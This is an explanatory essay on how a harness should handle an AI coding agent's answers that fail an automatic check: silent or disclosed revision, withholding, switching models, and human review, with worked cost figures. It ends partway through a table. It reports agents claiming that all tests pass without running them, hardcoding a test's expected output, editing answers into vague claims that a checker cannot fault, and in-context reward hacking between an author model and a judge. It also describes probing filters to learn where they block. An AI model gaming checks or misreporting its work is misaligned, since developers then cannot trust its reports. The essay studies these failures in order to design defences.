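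Another option is to revise only the drafts that seem likely to benefit. Zhang tested classifiers that selected these drafts using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every draft lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected drafts raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal task, revising every draft raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the records don't establish that every test was independent of the training.

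Revising answers can make some right answers wrong without changing overall accuracy, if it also fixes an equal number of wrong ones. In a deployed product, the clearest sign of this harm is a user saying that the first version was right, but users can only say this if they saw that version.

### Claims too vague to be wrong

An editor can also pass a check by deleting any claim that might fail it. Gao and colleagues compared RARR with an older editor called EFEC. One draft named the judge who led an Indian pay commission and said that the commission began in 2014 and reported in 2016. RARR corrected the year of the report to 2015. EFEC reduced the passage to "The 7th central pay commission in India was created in 2014," which is true but omits the judge and the report.

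On the same factual questions as before, EFEC raised the share of supported sentences to 48.3%, compared with 43.4% for RARR. But EFEC kept the original intent in only 16% of cases, so a designer who measured only support would choose the worse editor.

In the running example, the agent might change "all tests pass" to "the date parser should now handle most dates". A checker will struggle to find an error in the new sentence, but the sentence is less useful to the developer than "1 of 42 tests fails". Signs that revisions are making answers vaguer are shorter answers, fewer numbers and more words like "should" and "most". One remedy is to require every revised report to state how many tests ran and how many passed, so that a script can compare those numbers with the test output.

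Removing an unsupported claim is often right. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' test on biographies, the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying by the share of supported facts suggests that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. On their list questions, a larger share of the correct content was lost. In the version with the highest precision, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

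### An accurate report on faulty work

Suppose the hook gives the date-parser report to an editor, which changes "all tests pass" to "41 of 42 tests pass". The report now matches the test results, so it passes a second check. The developer is better off than with the false report, but she still doesn't have the parser she asked for, because it turns 29 February into 1 March.

A harness can detect whether a revision changed only the answer's wording by comparing the project's files before and after the revision. If the verdict changed from "error found" to "pass" and no file changed, the revision fixed only the wording. If the test file changed, the agent may have made the test agree with the faulty parser.

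Editing one sentence can also leave others out of date. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a model was asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five. Its draft said that he has five fingers on each hand, so he needs only one hand. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion that one hand is enough. In a work report, an editor could likewise correct "all tests pass" but leave the next sentence, "so the parser is ready to release". The check after a revision should therefore cover the whole answer.

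### Loops that run out of attempts

If each attempt repaired half of the remaining errors, three attempts would still leave one in eight errors. The real share is probably higher because the remaining errors tend to be harder to repair. Gou and colleagues found that two or three rounds brought most of the benefit.

Further rounds of revision can do harm when a model judges its own work. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models flagged more of their wrong answers as the rounds went on, but recognised fewer of their right answers as correct. The share of right answers they broke ended up larger than the share of wrong answers they fixed.

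When the agent reaches its limit on attempts, a harness like Claude Code keeps the last answer, even though it failed the check, and its text may not show that it failed. The last answer may also be worse than an earlier one. For example, the second attempt might fail one test and the third might fail four. A hook that counts attempts can save the version with the fewest failures. After the last attempt, it can restore that version and append the test results, so the developer gets the best parser the agent wrote and knows which test still fails.

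### Learning to satisfy the checker

A loop can also produce answers that the checker rates higher but people don't. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. "In-context" means that the effect comes entirely from the text that builds up in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated reward hacking with 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 acted as a judge, scoring each essay against a written guide and suggesting improvements. It also acted as the author and rewrote the essay. After five rounds, the judge's scores were much higher than those of human raters who used the same guide, and the human scores had fallen in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the human raters.

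The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores seems to have arisen mainly because the author and judge shared a conversation history. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier conversation, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem, and the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds.

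A checker in a revision loop should therefore start afresh each time, without the earlier drafts or its own earlier verdicts. It still needs the user's request and the evidence, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that a checker needs the conversation.

Tests can have the same weakness as model judges. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly revised code to raise a measured score. The score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of runs that optimised programs for graphics processors and 46.8% of runs on algorithm problems. These agents were trying to maximise a score, so the rates may be much lower for a hook that allows three attempts.

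In the running example, the agent could respond to the `test_leap_day` failure by adding a line that returns the expected date for that test's exact input. All 42 tests would then pass. A designer can detect this by keeping some tests that the agent never sees. If the visible tests improve and the hidden ones don't, the agent has probably fitted its code to the visible tests. The hook should show a hidden failure to the user rather than return it to the agent, because returning it would reveal the test.

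### What silence hides

A disclosed revision can have all of these faults, but the user has a chance to notice them. After a silent revision, she doesn't know that the agent and the checker disagreed. For example, someone who watched *In the Heat of the Night* in 1990 would probably object to the note "changed NBC to MeTV", but might not notice "MeTV" in a finished paragraph.

She also doesn't know which answers are less reliable. In the earlier example of an agent that is right 63% of the time, a report that passes the check is 79% likely to be correct. Suppose that revision fixes half of the wrong reports that the checker flags and introduces errors into a fifth of the correct ones it flags. The revised reports are only 57% likely to be correct. A second check would raise that figure, although it would tend to miss the errors the first one missed. Silent revision doesn't show the developer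 which reports were revised, so she has no reason to check those more carefully.

Repairing the answer silently also hides the agent's original false claim. The developer sees a true report that all tests pass, but she doesn't know that the agent first said so without running them. This matters if she later uses the same agent in a project without the hook.

The best argument for not telling the user about a revision is that a draft is unfinished work. An agent that runs the tests before it answers, finds a failure and fixes it doesn't have to describe its first attempt. If the harness holds back the draft, the user never reads the false claim and has no mistaken belief to correct. This argument is convincing when the user wants a single result and won't use the agent again. It is weaker for a developer who reads reports all day and uses them to decide which changes to inspect. The agent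 had declared the draft finished when it wasn't, and knowing this would help her judge how far to trust its next report.

### What disclosure costs

The report "I fixed the date parser. All 42 tests pass." is nine words long. Adding "Corrected after an automatic check: I first reported this without running the tests, and `test_leap_day` failed." makes it 25. One such note takes little time to read, but with the same agent and checker, 28 or 29 of every 100 reports would include one. Most of the notes would describe errors that no longer matter or never existed, and the developer would soon stop reading them. A note about an earlier error might also make a correct answer look less trustworthy.

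A designer can keep the explanation brief by putting a note under the answer, such as "Revised after a failed test", with a link to the first version and the verdict. The full explanation is worth including when the change affects something the user might act on. Gao and colleagues recommend telling readers which parts of a revised text still lack support, so that they don't assume the editor checked all of it.

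The harness should write the note from the saved draft and verdict, because a note the agent wrote would be one more unchecked claim.

The user doesn't need to be told about a change that can't affect what they believe or do, as when a script repairs a broken table or removes a double space. This doesn't apply to changes that could alter the meaning, and some formatting changes could. Rewriting "03/04" as "3 April", for example, changes the date if the original meant 4 March.

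The table shows both kinds of revision for three versions of the running example. The last version is the earlier false alarm, in which the agent ran `make test` but the script searched only for `pytest`.

| What happened | Silent revision | Disclosed revision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repaired the parser | "I fixed the date parser. All 42 tests pass." | "I fixed the date parser. All 42 tests pass. Corrected after an automatic check: I first reported this without running the tests, and `test_leap_day` failed." |
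| The agent used up three attempts | "I changed the date parser. 41 of 42 tests pass." | "I changed the date parser, but `test_leap_day` still fails after three attempts. My first report said that all tests pass, and I had not run them." |
| The check raised a false alarm | "I changed the date parser. It should now work." | "I changed the date parser. It should now work. Corrected after an automatic check: I first reported that all tests pass, but the check found no `pytest` command." |

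If the false alarm leads to a silent revision, a vague statement replaces a true one and the developer can't tell. If the revision is disclosed, she can see that the script looked for the wrong command, accept the repair and correct the script.

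## Withholding the answer, substituting another or asking a person

Revision only helps if the agent can produce an acceptable answer. Sometimes it can't, because it has used up its attempts or because the checker rejects any answer on the subject. The harness can then withhold the answer, have another model write one, or pass the case to a person. Companies withhold and substitute answers mostly to control dangerous or sensitive content, so the best-documented cases involve filters that assess risk. A designer who wants to check whether answers are correct has to adapt these filters.

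### Stopping an answer before or during delivery

If the harness withholds an answer, the user sees a notice instead. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier (a small model that screens text) stops one of Claude's answers, the developer's software receives a response with the usual success code and a `stop_reason` of "refusal". The response usually also includes a category, such as "cyber", and a sentence of explanation. The developer writes the notice, and Anthropic recommends making it friendly.

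A refusal doesn't count as an error, so software that monitors only errors will miss it. In a batch job, a refused request appears as a success. A company that summarises 1,000 contracts overnight could record 1,000 successes even though some of the summaries are empty.

The classifier may also act when half of the answer is already on the screen. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text. The software can delete it, but the user may already have read or copied it. Deleting dangerous instructions at least limits further copying. But if the agent falsely reported "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass", deleting the report without an explanation would leave a user who had read it believing a false claim that she can no longer look up. The notice should therefore correct the claim: "We removed this report because it said that all tests pass. 1 of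 42 fails."

The software must also remove the exchange from the model's prompt. Anthropic warns that Claude will keep refusing if the turn that triggered the refusal stays in the conversation, so the software has to remove it, reword it or clear the history. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole history. In the running example, that would delete the developer's description of the date format she needs. Removing only the triggering turn deletes less, but her screen may still show an exchange that is no longer in the prompt.

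False alarms do more harm when the system withholds or replaces a report than when it appends a verdict, because the user loses a correct report and cannot know that it was correct.

### ChatGPT's switch to a more cautious model

Substitution gives the user an answer when withholding would give her only a notice. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It chose reasoning models because, it said, they follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist attempts to manipulate them.

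Bellan (2025) reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that some ChatGPT models had repeatedly validated users' delusions, and that OpenAI faced a wrongful-death lawsuit after a teenager's suicide.

OpenAI began testing the router in the last weekend of September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said at the time that the system could switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 mid-chat, one message at a time, when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that this covers more than acute distress. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, and The Decoder reported that the switch only became obvious to users who asked.

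Telling users about a model switch only when they ask is weak disclosure, because a user has to suspect a switch before she asks. The router also chose a model for each message, so the default model might have been active again by the time she asked.

Many paying users were angry. According to Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they couldn't turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Nield also thought OpenAI clearly had a responsibility to vulnerable users, especially young ones, and an opt-out would have let those users avoid the safer model too. But a label on the reply would have answered much of the complaint about secrecy without an opt-out.

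In October, OpenAI changed which model answered sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations. It updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), and then sent those parts to that model. OpenAI said in a post quoted in CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* that ChatGPT would continue to name the active model "when asked".

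Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) confirmed that the company had re-routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It also estimated that responses falling short of OpenAI's guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common. That estimate compares two versions of GPT-5, so it doesn't measure the effect of the routing.

### Claude's fallback to a less capable model

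In Anthropic's fallback, a second model takes over after a refusal, whereas ChatGPT's router chose a model for each message. Anthropic introduced the fallback with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, which it described as far more capable than any model it had previously offered to the general public. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* as they stood in autumn 2026.

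| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with possible harmful uses, such as virology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Some work on building frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |

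Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright, without a fallback.

The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger the switch. If the date-parser project contained malware as test data, the developer could ask about dates and get an answer from Opus 4.8.

In Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, a user whose flagged request is switched to a less capable model sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on the less capable model unless she changes it back. If she turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and she decides whether to edit her message or send it to the less capable model.

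Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface have to switch the fallback on. Otherwise, their software receives the refusal. When the fallback is used, the response includes the name of the model that answered, a marker where one model took over from another, and a record of each attempt. Users see only what the developer chooses to display.

A notice that depends only on the marker will miss some substitutions. After a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. These answers have no marker because no model refused them, so the developer's software has to read the record of attempts instead. At launch, the marker was also missing from streamed answers if the refusal came before any output (Bricken, Murag and Grace, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, June 2026).

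A streamed answer can also come from two models. If the classifier intervenes partway through, the second model continues from the partial text, so a label that names only the second model would be wrong for the first part.

Claude Code's hooks leave a similar gap. The PostModelSwitch hook runs after a fallback that changes the session's model. Anthropic states that the hook does not run when a model from a fallback chain serves a single turn, because the session's model stays the same. A log built from this hook alone would record the wrong model for that turn. The PreModelSwitch hook can't prevent an automatic fallback, since it runs only when a user or a program requests a switch.

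When a model fails a task, a verification hook would usually need to pass the task to a stronger model. The second answer still needs a check, because different models make many of the same mistakes. It should also carry a label showing the user that another model wrote it, particularly if she has learned to trust the first model with some tasks and not others.

### Whether to explain a block

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave users no notice. According to its system card, Anthropic's document on the model's safety, the model would respond less effectively to requests about developing frontier language models. The passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* adds that Anthropic would weaken the answers through methods such as changing the prompt, rather than hand the request to another model, and that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

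Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It apologised and made the blocks visible, with the same fallback to Opus 4.8 that it already used for cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic called its decision to hide a safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" in a post quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), but the post also made a real argument for hiding one. Someone who sees a notice each time can reword the request until the notice disappears, and so learn where the filter's limit is. Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to withstand such probing and take longer to build, while hidden ones can have a narrower target and very few false alarms.

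The argument for secretly weakening answers is less convincing when the attacker is well funded. A rival laboratory could probably detect weakened answers by giving Fable 5 problems the laboratory had already solved. An ordinary developer has no reason to run such a test, so the secrecy would mislead her more than the rival.

Silent safeguards are also worse for honest users. mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that a user can work around a visible false alarm but can't detect a silent one. A request to split training across several graphics cards looks much the same for a small private model as for a frontier one. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that the line between frontier development and other AI research is blurry, and that Anthropic's earlier filters often blocked harmless requests.

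Although only an estimated 0.03% of requests, or about 3 in 10,000, would get a weakened answer, a user who knows about the safeguard and gets a poor answer in a related field can't rule out that the safeguard weakened it. Anthropic also loses some of the reports of mistaken blocks that it asks for so that it can narrow its filters, because users can't report blocks they haven't noticed.

A designer can choose how much to tell the user about a refusal. The table gives four possible notices for a coding agent that has refused to work on a project containing malware as test data.

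| Notice | What an honest user can do | What someone probing the filter learns |
|---|---|---|
| None, and a weaker answer | Nothing, unless she happens to notice | Very little |
| "We can't show this answer." | Contact support or use another tool | That this request triggers a filter |
| "We can't show this answer because it may involve malware." | Look for security-related files, or explain her purpose | Which filter the request triggers |
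| "The file `sample_virus.py` triggered our malware filter." | Remove that file and try again | Exactly what to change |

Anthropic's current notices are closest to the third row. The notices give attackers some help, as does Anthropic's advice that editing the message before a retry often works. But Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for refusals that arrive before any output if they concern biology, frontier model development or extracting the model's reasoning. Honest users pay for false alarms too, although Anthropic says it chose these categories because it measures few false alarms in them.

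The fourth row is nearly always better for a check on a work report, because the developer doesn't want to get a false report past the checker and needs to know which test failed.

### When a person should decide

Some decisions depend on facts or authority that no model has. Suppose a company's leave policy contradicts itself and its chatbot can't write an answer that passes the check. Someone in the personnel department can decide what leave an employee is entitled to, but a second model can't, however capable it is.

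Disagreement between checkers is another good reason to ask a person, if a person can settle it. *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a guide from Temporal, which makes software for running multi-step processes, gives an example from content moderation. A language model labels a user's post "safe", "review" or "block", and fixed rules can then change the label to "block". The model passes a friendly product review, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The final record includes both the rule and the model's original reasoning. Temporal suggests sending posts labelled "review" to a person.

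A reviewer of an agent's answer needs the user's request, the draft, the verdict and the evidence for the verdict. In the false alarm where the agent ran `make test` but the script searched only for `pytest`, a reviewer who sees only the draft and the verdict "no test run found" will probably accept the verdict. If she also has the command record, she can find `make test` in seconds, release the report and have someone correct the script.

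A user who appeals a block usually can't supply the withheld answer, because they never saw it. OpenAI asks people whose legitimate requests it repeatedly blocks to send the exact safety message, the model and product, the time and the request's identifier. The harness should save the withheld answer under that identifier so the reviewer can find it.

The false-alarm rate largely determines how many cases reviewers get, especially if real problems are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a company's checker detected 90% of these messages, and a person reviewed every message it flagged. The table shows the result for a million messages, assuming each review takes three minutes.

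| False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 522 hours |
| 0.1% | 450 | about 1,000 | 72 hours |

Even the checker with the lower rate would send reviewers more than twice as many false alarms as real cases. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

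Coding agents make mistakes far more often, so a smaller share of the flagged reports are false alarms. In the earlier example of an agent that is right 63% of the time, the checker would flag 28 or 29 of every 100 reports for a reviewer, and only about six of those would be false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flagged reports would still take almost five hours.

A company can avoid some repeated reviews by deciding once whether to trust a user. For example, Anthropic lets organisations with legitimate security or life-sciences work apply for verification, which can give them access with fewer restrictions. This works for filters that restrict certain subjects, but a trusted developer's agent can still write a false report.

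Human reviewers don't always agree either. When clinicians assessed ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations, they agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases. A company could have two people review the most serious cases separately, which would double the cost of reviewing those cases.

The harness also needs a rule for when nobody replies. An employee who asks about leave on a Friday evening can probably wait until Monday if she knows from the notice that she will have to. A developer halfway through a release needs a response sooner, and would be better off getting the draft and the failed verdict after a few minutes than a promise that someone is looking at it.

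## Comparing the actions with numbers

Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. A hook checks each answer, and the designer has to decide what happens to the ones it flags. This example uses three average rates from Luo and colleagues, whose ten agents checked their own work on command-line tasks: a detection rate of 61.43%, a false-alarm rate of 9.75% and a repair rate of 49.36%. The false-alarm rate includes the few checks of correct solutions that gave no usable result.

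The agents in that study got only 31.93% of their first solutions right, so the detection and repair rates may not hold for an agent that is right 90% of the time. The rates also varied a lot between agents in the study. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent, detected 69.75% of its wrong solutions and repaired 23.65% of the ones it detected. GPT-5.5 detected only 49.60% of its wrong solutions but repaired 75.46% of the ones it detected.

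### One thousand answers at 90% accuracy

With the average rates, the checker sorts the drafts like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 61 | 39 | 100 |
| Correct drafts | 88 | 812 | 900 |
| Total | 149 | 851 | 1,000 |

Only 41% of the flagged drafts are wrong, because correct drafts outnumber wrong ones nine to one and the check flags some correct drafts by mistake. Of the drafts that pass, 95.5% are correct.

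The next table shows what happens to the drafts under each action. It uses three invented assumptions: revision spoils 20% of the correct answers that were flagged by mistake, a substitute model gets 70% of the flagged questions right, and users and reviewers who check an answer always judge and fix it correctly. The last assumption is optimistic.

| Action on the flagged drafts | Correct answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered |
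|---|---|---|
| Show unchanged | 900 | 100 |
| Append a verdict, and users ignore it | 900 | 100, of which 61 carry a warning |
| Append a verdict, and users check and fix every flagged answer | 961 | 39 |
| Revise, silently or with disclosure | 913 | 87 |
| Withhold | 812 | 39, and 149 users get no answer |
| Substitute another model's answer | 917 | 83 |
| Escalate to a person | 961 | 39 |

Revision repairs about 30 of the 61 detected errors and breaks about 18 of the 88 correct answers, for a net gain of 13. Appended verdicts can help a lot or not at all, depending on how users respond to warnings. They match revision if users check and fix about 21% of the 61 detected errors, which is 13.

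Withholding keeps 61 wrong answers from reaching users, but it also withholds 88 correct ones. Substitution helps only if the second model gets more than 59% of the flagged questions right, because 59% of the flagged drafts were already correct. That could be hard, because the flagged questions are probably harder than average.

None of the actions corrects the 39 errors that the checker missed. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, call detection the bottleneck for this reason. In their experiments, a checker looked up chemical facts in databases and gave the model the correct values. The model then repaired 80–97% of the errors that the checker caught. With repair that good, only better detection could help much. In the 1,000-answer example, improving repair could help more than improving detection. Revision would produce 942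 correct answers if the repair rate rose to 97%, compared with 932 if detection were perfect and the repair rate stayed the same.

Using GPT-5.5's own rates instead of the averages narrows the gap between revision and appended verdicts. Revision then gives 922 correct answers, and appended verdicts give 950 if users check every flagged answer. Users would have to check about 45% of the flagged answers for appended verdicts to match revision, compared with 21% under the averages.

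### How many correct answers revision can afford to break

The 20% in the table is a guess, so it helps to know how wrong it could be before revision stops being worthwhile. The calculation uses *a* for base accuracy, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, as before, and adds two quantities:

- *r* is the repair rate.
- *h* is the share of false alarms in which revision turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

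Out of all drafts, revision repairs a share of (1 − *a*)*dr* and breaks a share of *afh*. Revision breaks even when these are equal, which gives:

*h* = (1 − *a*)*dr* ÷ (*af*)

In the example, this is (0.1 × 0.6143 × 0.4936) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0975), or about 35%. If revision makes more than 35% of the correct answers that the checker flags wrong, showing every draft unchanged would be better.

Polat and colleagues derive the same formula in different notation and test it. For molecular formulas, the models were wrong 22% of the time, the checker detected 82% of those errors, and the models repaired 97% of the detected errors. The formula predicts that 4.5% of answers would still be wrong, not counting any correct answers that were made wrong. The measured figure was 4%.

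They also have some evidence on *h*. In 52 chemistry tasks, each attempted by four models, the checker flagged 58% of the answers, and revision made 8% of all the initially correct answers wrong. If the checker flagged correct and wrong answers equally often, *h* was about 14%. Accuracy fell from 83% to 80%, which could easily be due to chance. Almost none of the flags concerned anything the answer depended on. When the researchers added a check on the final quantity itself, accuracy rose to 90%.

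By the same formula, a checker that flags nearly everything can lower accuracy in a revision loop. Polat and colleagues tried a second detector that compared several answers from the same model and flagged disagreement. It raised detection of errors in formation energies, a measure of how stable a material is, from 19% to about 95%. But for Claude Sonnet 5 it also flagged 94% of the correct values, and accuracy didn't improve. In the 1,000-answer example, revision using a checker with those two rates would repair 47 answers and break 169, leaving 778 correct. The break-even *h* would be under 6%.

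Weighting repairs and damage equally may also overstate the value of revision. Zhang proposes a multiplier for damage but sets it to 1 in the experiments. If breaking a correct answer is twice as bad as leaving a wrong one alone, the break-even *h* falls to 17%, and revision with an *h* of 20% does more harm than good.

### What the user knows about the revised answers

Of the 149 revised answers, 30 were errors that revision corrected, 70 were correct and stayed correct, and 49 were wrong after revision. About 67% of the revised answers are correct, compared with 95.5% of the answers that passed.

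After silent revision, the user sees 1,000 answers that all look alike, and about 91% of them are correct. With disclosure, she can tell which answers were revised. These make up 15% of the total and contain 49 of the 87 remaining errors, so she can find more than half of the errors by checking only the revised answers. Without disclosure, she would have to check all 1,000 or choose some at random.

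### The same checker with a weaker agent

At the base accuracy that Luo and colleagues actually measured, revision is a much easier choice.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Base accuracy 90% | Base accuracy 31.93% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged drafts | 149 | 449 |
| Share of flagged drafts that are wrong | 41% | 93% |
| Share of passed drafts that are correct | 95.5% | 52% |
| Correct if shown unchanged | 900 | 319 |
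| Correct after revision | 913 | 519 |
| Correct if users check and fix every flagged answer | 961 | 737 |
| Share of revised answers that are correct | 67% | 51% |

With the weaker agent, revision fixes about 206 wrong answers and breaks 6 correct ones. Even if it broke every correct answer that the checker flagged, only 31 would be lost. Appending the checker's verdicts to the answers would match revision only if users checked and fixed 48% of the flagged answers themselves.

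Multiplying the averages slightly overstates the repairs, because the agents that repaired best also had fewer errors to repair. The real agents still finished higher, at 57.34%, because they kept working after the first round of checks.

A pass is right only about half the time here, whichever action the designer chooses for the flagged drafts.

At the other extreme, a very accurate agent gives few wrong answers for revision to correct. With the same rates and an *h* of 20%, revision lowers accuracy once the agent is right more than 94% of the time. According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), for revision to break even, the share of wrong answers it corrects must be three times the share of correct answers it damages if base accuracy is 75%, and 19 times if base accuracy is 95%.

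Two real cases are close to this limit. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so revision could not have raised the score much. Reitich points out that one can't tell from the published totals whether GPT-4 repaired none of the nine and broke eight correct answers, or repaired all nine and broke 17. In Polat and colleagues' test on 35 physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got everything right before the check. After revision, they got one and two constants wrong, respectively. All of these errors came from false alarms, and correcting an outdated reference value eliminated them.

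A designer who upgrades the agent should therefore recalculate the break-even share, but the old rates of correcting and spoiling answers may no longer apply. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, for each of 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 correct ones. Both rates differed between the two arrangements, so a designer can't measure them with one pair of models and assume they hold for another.

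### Pricing delay, checking and wrong answers

Counting correct answers ignores the time users spend getting them. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) adds up the costs of each query: the processing fee and a price for each second of delay, for a wrong answer and for no answer. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) similarly lets the cost of a correct answer include the time an expert spends reviewing and fixing it.

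For the 1,000 answers, it is simplest to measure everything in minutes of the user's time. Suppose that:

- Checking a flagged answer takes five minutes, and fixing an error takes ten more.
- Revision takes two minutes, but costs the user only one, because she can do something else for part of the wait.
- Each wrong answer that she relies on costs her *L* minutes later.

The table gives the total cost for the agent that is right 90% of the time.

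| Action | *L* = 5 minutes | *L* = 20 minutes | *L* = 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show unchanged | 8.3 hours | 33.3 hours | 100 hours |
| Revise silently | 9.8 hours | 31.6 hours | 89.7 hours |
| Append a verdict, and the user checks every flagged answer | 25.9 hours | 35.5 hours | 61.2 hours |

Showing the draft takes the least time overall if a wrong answer wastes less than about 12 minutes. Between 12 and 25 minutes, silent revision takes the least. Above 25 minutes, appending a verdict does, because the user's checks remove twice as many errors as the agent's repairs and don't introduce new ones.

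These thresholds are sensitive to assumptions about the user. If she has nothing else to do while she waits, revision takes up the full two minutes of her time and is never the best of the three options. The best choice then switches from showing the draft unchanged to appending a verdict when a wrong answer would waste about 22 minutes. If she checks only half of the flagged answers, chosen at random, silent revision takes less of her time than appending until a wrong answer wastes about 30 minutes. If she can't judge the answer at all, appending a verdict removes no more errors than showing the draft unchanged, so revision is the better of the two once an error wastes more than about 12 minutes.

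Disclosed revision takes the same total time as silent revision if the user ignores the note, apart from the seconds she spends reading it. If she uses the note to check every revised answer, the total is only about 20 minutes more over 1,000 answers than with an appended verdict. Revision saves her from fixing 13 errors, but waiting for the revisions uses up the time she saves.

With the weaker agent, disclosed revision saves about 26 hours compared with appended verdicts, because the user still checks 449 answers but has 218 errors to fix instead of 418. Silent revision takes the least time for that agent when an error loses the user between about 2 and 20 minutes. Above that, disclosing the revisions and having the user check them takes less time.

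Withholding a flagged draft does less harm than showing it only if a missing answer does less than 41% of the harm of a wrong one. The threshold is 41% because that is the precision of the error signal, the share of flagged drafts that are actually wrong. A less precise checker would make withholding harder to justify. For a question about a medicine's dose, a missing answer might do far less harm than a wrong one. For a report on work the agent has already done, the user would probably prefer a doubtful description to none.

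The processing fee for checking and revising an answer can be small. Polat and colleagues paid about $0.004 for a plain answer. Their check-and-revise method averaged 1.75 model calls per answer, which adds about $3 per 1,000 answers. Having the model criticise its own answer took three calls, and generating eight answers to choose from took eight. Coding agents use far more text. The successful runs for which Luo and colleagues report costs averaged between 345,000 and 683,000 tokens, so sending such an agent back to work could add noticeably to the bill.

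### Choosing the action by severity

A hook can treat flagged answers differently depending on the problem. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (Rossiello and Subramanian, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose questions about live data and write programs to answer them. Before a program runs in the finished application, another agent checks its syntax, the software it depends on and the format of its data. If sample data is available, the checking agent also runs the program on it. The agent sorts any problems into errors, warnings and information. An error blocks the program, which can go back for another attempt with the reasons attached. A warning lets the program run with a caveat.

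Rossiello and Subramanian present use cases but no formal benchmark, so they don't measure how well this sorting works. Their demonstration also shows that a single status can hide a check that didn't run. The validation report for a program that analysed public events in New York's parks has the status "validated" and lists no issues, although its entry for the runtime check is "false". A designer who copies the three levels should add a fourth for checks that didn't run.

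Sorting the flags by source can improve the results in the 1,000-answer example. Suppose a test script raised 50 of the 149 flags, 40 of them correctly, and a model raised the other 99, only 21 of them correctly. These numbers are invented, but a script will often be more precise than a model's opinion. Revising the 50 answers flagged by the script would repair about 20 errors and break 2 correct answers. Revising the 99 flagged by the model would repair about 11 and break 16. It is better to revise after a failed test and append the model's flags as caveats. That gives 918 correct answers if users ignore the caveats and 939 if they check them all, compared with 913 from revising all 149.

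By the same reasoning, revising in response to a single group of flags helps overall only if the share of correct flags in that group exceeds *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*), which is about 29% here. The share is well above that for the script's flags and below it, at 22%, for the model's.

Severe consequences don't make a model's suspicion more likely to be right, but they can justify a stronger action because a mistake would do more harm. The table applies this to the date parser, with losses again measured in minutes.

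| Flag | Chance that it is right | Cost if it is right and nobody acts | Expected loss | Action |
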